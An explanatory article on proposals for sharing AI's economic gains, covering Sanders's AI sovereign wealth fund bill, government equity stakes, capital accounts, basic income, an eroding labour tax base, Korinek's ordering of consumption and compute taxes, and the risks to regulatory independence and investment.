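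Casey Newton wrote in Platformer in July that there was "now bipartisan support for a sovereign wealth fund paid for by AI companies". That is roughly true of the idea, but no bill to create such a fund has bipartisan support.

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a federal fund overseen by a seven-member commission, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government would also gain votes and seats on their boards. The public would get dividends and money for housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

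Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Paying all of the roughly 340 million Americans, including children, would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 per cent of the fund, before any spending on housing.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. He signed an executive order calling for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has since taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum. The income from those shares goes to the government with no specified use. If AI shares were handled the same way, nothing would direct their income to people who had lost work because of AI. By July the White House had released no details of its plans for AI companies.

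Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Trump, a Republican president, both like the idea of the public owning part of the AI industry. But Sanders would compel companies to give up half of their equity, while Trump would negotiate for much less. No bill appears to have the support of both. Sanders's bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and it will probably lapse with the other AI bills in early January.

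### Capital accounts

The shares in a capital account belong to an individual. American children born from 2025 to 2028 already qualify for one, called a Trump Account, with $1,000 from the Treasury. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them to young adults starting work and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, then eventually to every adult of working age. Holders could spend the money on retraining, moving or getting a professional qualification.

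Anthropic would also let the government fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. Trump's officials have discussed the same idea, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

An account holding $1,000 that grows at 5 per cent a year above inflation reaches about $2,400 after 18 years but only about $1,280 after five. A bookkeeper who received $1,000 in 2026 and lost her job in 2031 could pay for a short course, or live on the money for a week or two. Giving $1,000 to each of roughly 200 million working-age adults would cost $200 billion.

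Politicians would find it harder to take money from 200 million personal accounts than from one fund. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend from the state's fund by about half to help with a budget shortfall. But with personal accounts, each person bears the risk alone. Someone who loses her job in a stock market crash may have to sell her shares at a low price, and the people in the worst trouble will empty their accounts first.

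### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. An agency that already sends out pensions, such as the Social Security Administration, could run it. The Windfall Trust says Anthropic would move towards a basic income only if unemployment rose above historical peaks. At first, payments would depend partly on what people used to earn, and they would become more equal over time.

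A basic income of $1,000 a month for each adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than 60 per cent of all federal revenue in 2025. The net cost would be lower, because the government could tax the money back from people who still had good incomes. A lawyer who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would be no worse off. But her tax rate would have to rise, and high tax rates give people less reason to work. That matters much less in an economy that no longer needs most people's labour, so it makes sense to reserve a basic income for that worst case.

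That is also the case in which taxes on wages would raise the least.

### The shrinking tax base

In his September 2025 interview with Sablik, Anton Korinek estimated that roughly two-thirds of American income and probably more than two-thirds of tax revenue came from labour. Federal accounts for 2025 are broadly consistent with this. About half of federal revenue came from the individual income tax, which falls mostly on wages, and a third from payroll taxes, which fall almost entirely on wages. The corporate income tax raised less than a tenth.

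The effect of a falling labour share on revenue depends on three things:

revenue = output × (labour share × tax rate on labour + capital share × tax rate on capital)

Suppose the government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 10 per cent, close to the gap that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo found. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it collects 22 per cent of output. If the labour share falls to 45 per cent, as in the extreme scenario from Korinek and his colleagues, it collects only 19 per cent. In a $30 trillion economy, that is a loss of $900 billion a year, just as more people need help.

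Fast growth could make up for this. The government would collect as much as before if output were 16 per cent higher, and in the extreme scenario the economy grows almost that much in a year. The effect on the budget would be worse if AI were only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. If the labour share fell by the same amount but output rose by only 2 per cent, revenue would fall by about 12 per cent.

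A programme that depends on payroll taxes could run short even if the economy grows fast. In the example where total revenue recovers, total wages are still 13 per cent lower. OpenAI warned in its April paper that AI could "erode the tax base that funds core programs like Social Security", as InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reported. The Congressional Budget Office already expects Social Security's old-age fund to run out by 2032, for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress could pay pensions from other taxes, but it would have to vote to do so.

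According to New India Abroad, Gopinath also told a Harvard symposium that AI posed deeper risks to jobs and fiscal systems if governments did nothing. She added that job losses could far exceed those after the 2008 financial crisis, particularly if a recession hit in the next few years.

### Korinek's order of taxes

Korinek told Sablik about a paper on this problem that he and a co-author had prepared for a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting. They argue that governments may want to tax consumption more as labour becomes less important. If human consumption later becomes less important too, governments may have to tax the capital behind AI systems.

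An invented example shows the reason for this order. An economy produces $100 a year, and its government needs $20. Households spend part of the output, and firms invest the rest in buildings and machines.

| Stage | Wages | Capital income | Household spending | Tax rate needed on wages | On spending | On capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $60 | $40 | $80 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
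| Labour matters less | $20 | $80 | $80 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Household spending also matters less | $20 | $80 | $20 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

When wages fall to $20, no tax on them can raise enough. A tax on spending or on capital income could each raise enough at 25 per cent, and economists often prefer the tax on spending because it discourages investment less. Suppose a woman has $100 and the government takes a fifth of whatever she spends. She can buy $80 of goods now. If she invests the money for a year at 5 per cent, she can buy $84 of goods, which is 5 per cent more than she could buy now. A 20 per cent tax on her investment income would cut her return to 4 per cent.

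At the last stage, most of what the economy produces goes into chips, power stations and data centres for AI systems. Few people buy anything the government can tax, so it has to tax the machines.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes some of the taxes that Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also of the University of Virginia, want economists to study. One is a "token tax" on AI output sold to end users, which suits the period when people are still the main consumers. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on computing hardware might work better once AI systems use much of the economy's resources. Hardware taxes would discourage investment, but by then they could be the only way to collect some of AI's gains.

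Korinek did not tell Sablik at what labour share or date to move from one tax to the next. His sequence also conflicts with the advice of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who would raise taxes on capital now so that firms stop replacing people just to save tax. Korinek is mainly concerned with maintaining tax revenue, so he can leave taxing capital until later.

The United States would have to build much of the system for taxing consumption, because it is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national value-added tax (VAT). Firms add VAT to their prices, subtract the VAT they paid to suppliers, and send the difference to the government. John Horton, an MIT economist on Anthropic's advisory council, calls the tax "to an extent, self-enforcing", because a firm needs its suppliers' invoices to claim back the VAT it paid. He also calls it "non-distortionary",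 which goes too far, because the tax reduces what wages can buy and so gives people less reason to work.

Poor families spend nearly everything they earn, so a tax on spending takes a larger share of their income than of rich families' income. The government could return some of the revenue in equal payments, which would amount to a small basic income.

### Other ideas Anthropic collected

In October 2025, Anthropic published nine categories of ideas, which included the taxes from Korinek and Lockwood. Most of the ideas came from its advisers, independent researchers and participants in its Economic Futures symposia. Anthropic sorted them by how severe AI's effects might be and stressed that they weren't necessarily its own positions.

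Some proposals would make sense almost regardless of AI, including faster permits for power lines and a subsidy of $10,000 a year for each trainee. For a moderate disruption, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggested a programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance that would at first cost about $700 million a year. If a million people lost their jobs, that would be $700 each. They thought a tax on the AI revenue of the most valuable firms could pay for a larger version.

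For the most severe disruption, the collection includes wealth funds and a proposal for a British "AI Bond", which would invest in the AI industry and spread the returns across the country. It also includes a low-rate tax on the wealth of businesses, proposed by the tax specialist David Gamage. He compares this to the way an investment manager charges a fee on the money she manages as well as a share of the profits. A company worth $500 billion that reported no profit would pay no income tax, but a 0.5 per cent wealth tax would still collect $2.5 billion. The weak point is valuing private companies, because nobody knows exactly what one is worth until someone buys it.

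### What the companies have offered

Anthropic acknowledged that taxes on tokens and computing power would directly reduce its revenue and profit, but said they deserved serious study. OpenAI's paper also includes ideas that would cost the company money, such as higher taxes on corporate income and on large capital gains, and possible "taxes related to automated labor", as Fortune (2026) reported. However, a company can support a tax without paying anything until Congress passes it.

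OpenAI's firm commitments are small. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces OpenAI's paper, calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI announced grants for 14 outside projects, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The recipients include the Tax Foundation, which will compare ways to tax an AI economy, and the Windfall Trust. Both were already commenting on these questions, and OpenAI now funds some of their work.

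The 5 per cent stake would be worth over 20,000 times as much as the cash grants, but OpenAI has not committed to it. The talks were "very preliminary" in July, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

Anthropic committed $10 million to its Economic Futures programme in 2025. In June 2026 it announced a further $200 million to research AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune. The $200 million is a lot of money for research, but it comes to 74 cents for each American adult, and none of it is income for people who lose work. The Windfall Trust points out that Anthropic hasn't promised the public any equity, and says sharing some when it sells stock to investors would be a good test of whether the company means what it says.

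The companies may have other reasons to offer shares. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, host Sebastian Mallaby raised the possibility that Altman wanted to win over the public or the government. Tom's Hardware noted that news of the stake came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Nobody has shown that the events were connected, but a company whose models the government can delay would benefit from having its regulator as a shareholder.

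### Political control

The government's financial interest is a problem even if OpenAI's motives are good, because officials deciding whether a model was safe would know that delaying it could cost the public money. Axios gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. If safety officials delayed that company's new model and its value fell by a tenth, the public would lose $6 billion. With the 50 per cent stake Sanders wants, the public would lose $150 billion.

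John Cochrane's warning about political influence over technology applies even more strongly to a government that holds half the votes. A president could use board seats to protect jobs in a swing state or to influence what a chatbot tells voters.

The usual remedy is to give the fund independent managers and non-voting shares. Norway also keeps its fund out of Norwegian companies, so its managers can't favour businesses at home. An American fund set up to own American AI companies couldn't do that. Non-voting shares would stop officials from running the companies, but the shares would still lose value when a regulator delayed a model. A fund that invested across the whole economy would have much less at stake in any one decision.

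Sanders wants to keep the votes, because for him public control is one of the reasons to have a fund. When he introduced his bill, he said Americans "should be able to stop what's bad" as well as share in the financial gains (Fortune, 2026).

### Lower investment and capital flight

Investors may put less money into AI if they expect to lose part of what they build. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and will be worth $120 million. If its owners know they will pay a levy of 5 per cent of its value, they keep $114 million, so they still build it. If they instead think there is an even chance of losing half its value, they expect to keep $90 million on average, so they don't build it.

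Sanders's levy would be a one-time tax on existing shares, so it couldn't undo investments companies have already made. But it could discourage new investment if investors feared that Congress would do it again, and a government that had taken half of an industry would struggle to convince them it wouldn't. Companies or their shareholders could also challenge the bill in court as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

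Sanders argues that the public has a claim because AI companies built their models from "the work of millions and millions of people". His argument supports giving people a share, but Congress can't use it to work out how large the share can be before investment suffers. Some loss of investment might be acceptable. If companies are now building too many data centres, as railway companies once laid too much track, a small levy could prevent some waste.

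Oil funds have an advantage here because nobody can move an oil field, while an AI company can move its patents and head office, and founders of new ones could register them abroad from the start. Gamage proposes taxing companies according to where their customers are. Suppose an AI company makes a $10 billion profit worldwide and 60 per cent of its sales are in the United States, but it reports most of the profit in a tax haven. Under his rule, the United States would tax $6 billion of the profit wherever the company reported it. A VAT works in a similar way, since it also depends on where customers are, and few of them would move abroad to avoid it.

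### Sharing gains between countries

Taxing by customer would also help countries that use AI but don't make it. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, for example, the Philippines loses the workers' taxes and has to support the unemployed, while the bank and its AI supplier report their profits elsewhere. The workers would also get nothing from an American wealth fund.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI wrote that "the solutions" must "ultimately be global", but its Public Wealth Fund is for a single country's citizens. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would give each person on Earth about $5 a year. Many governments would also struggle to deliver larger sums, since only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection, according to figures that Anthropic cites.

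Tax treaties are the most likely way to share more. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals' profits, which reduces the reward for moving to a tax haven. The United States has since won its companies an exemption from the main rules. A companion plan to let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from local customers has not come into force. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an agreement that the United States rejects would not reach most of the money.

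The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a more ambitious scheme called Plan A, which is mainly meant to slow AI down. Under the plan, the United States and China would limit the world's computing power for AI and require permits to use it. The permits would also capture a large share of the gains from AI. According to the Windfall Trust, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit revenue alone could pay for much more welfare spending. He also thinks a central authority over computing and research would leave too little room for experiment.

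The Windfall Trust is using its OpenAI grant to set up an international working group on economic preparation and coordination. The grant projects run for six months, and their results are due in 2027.
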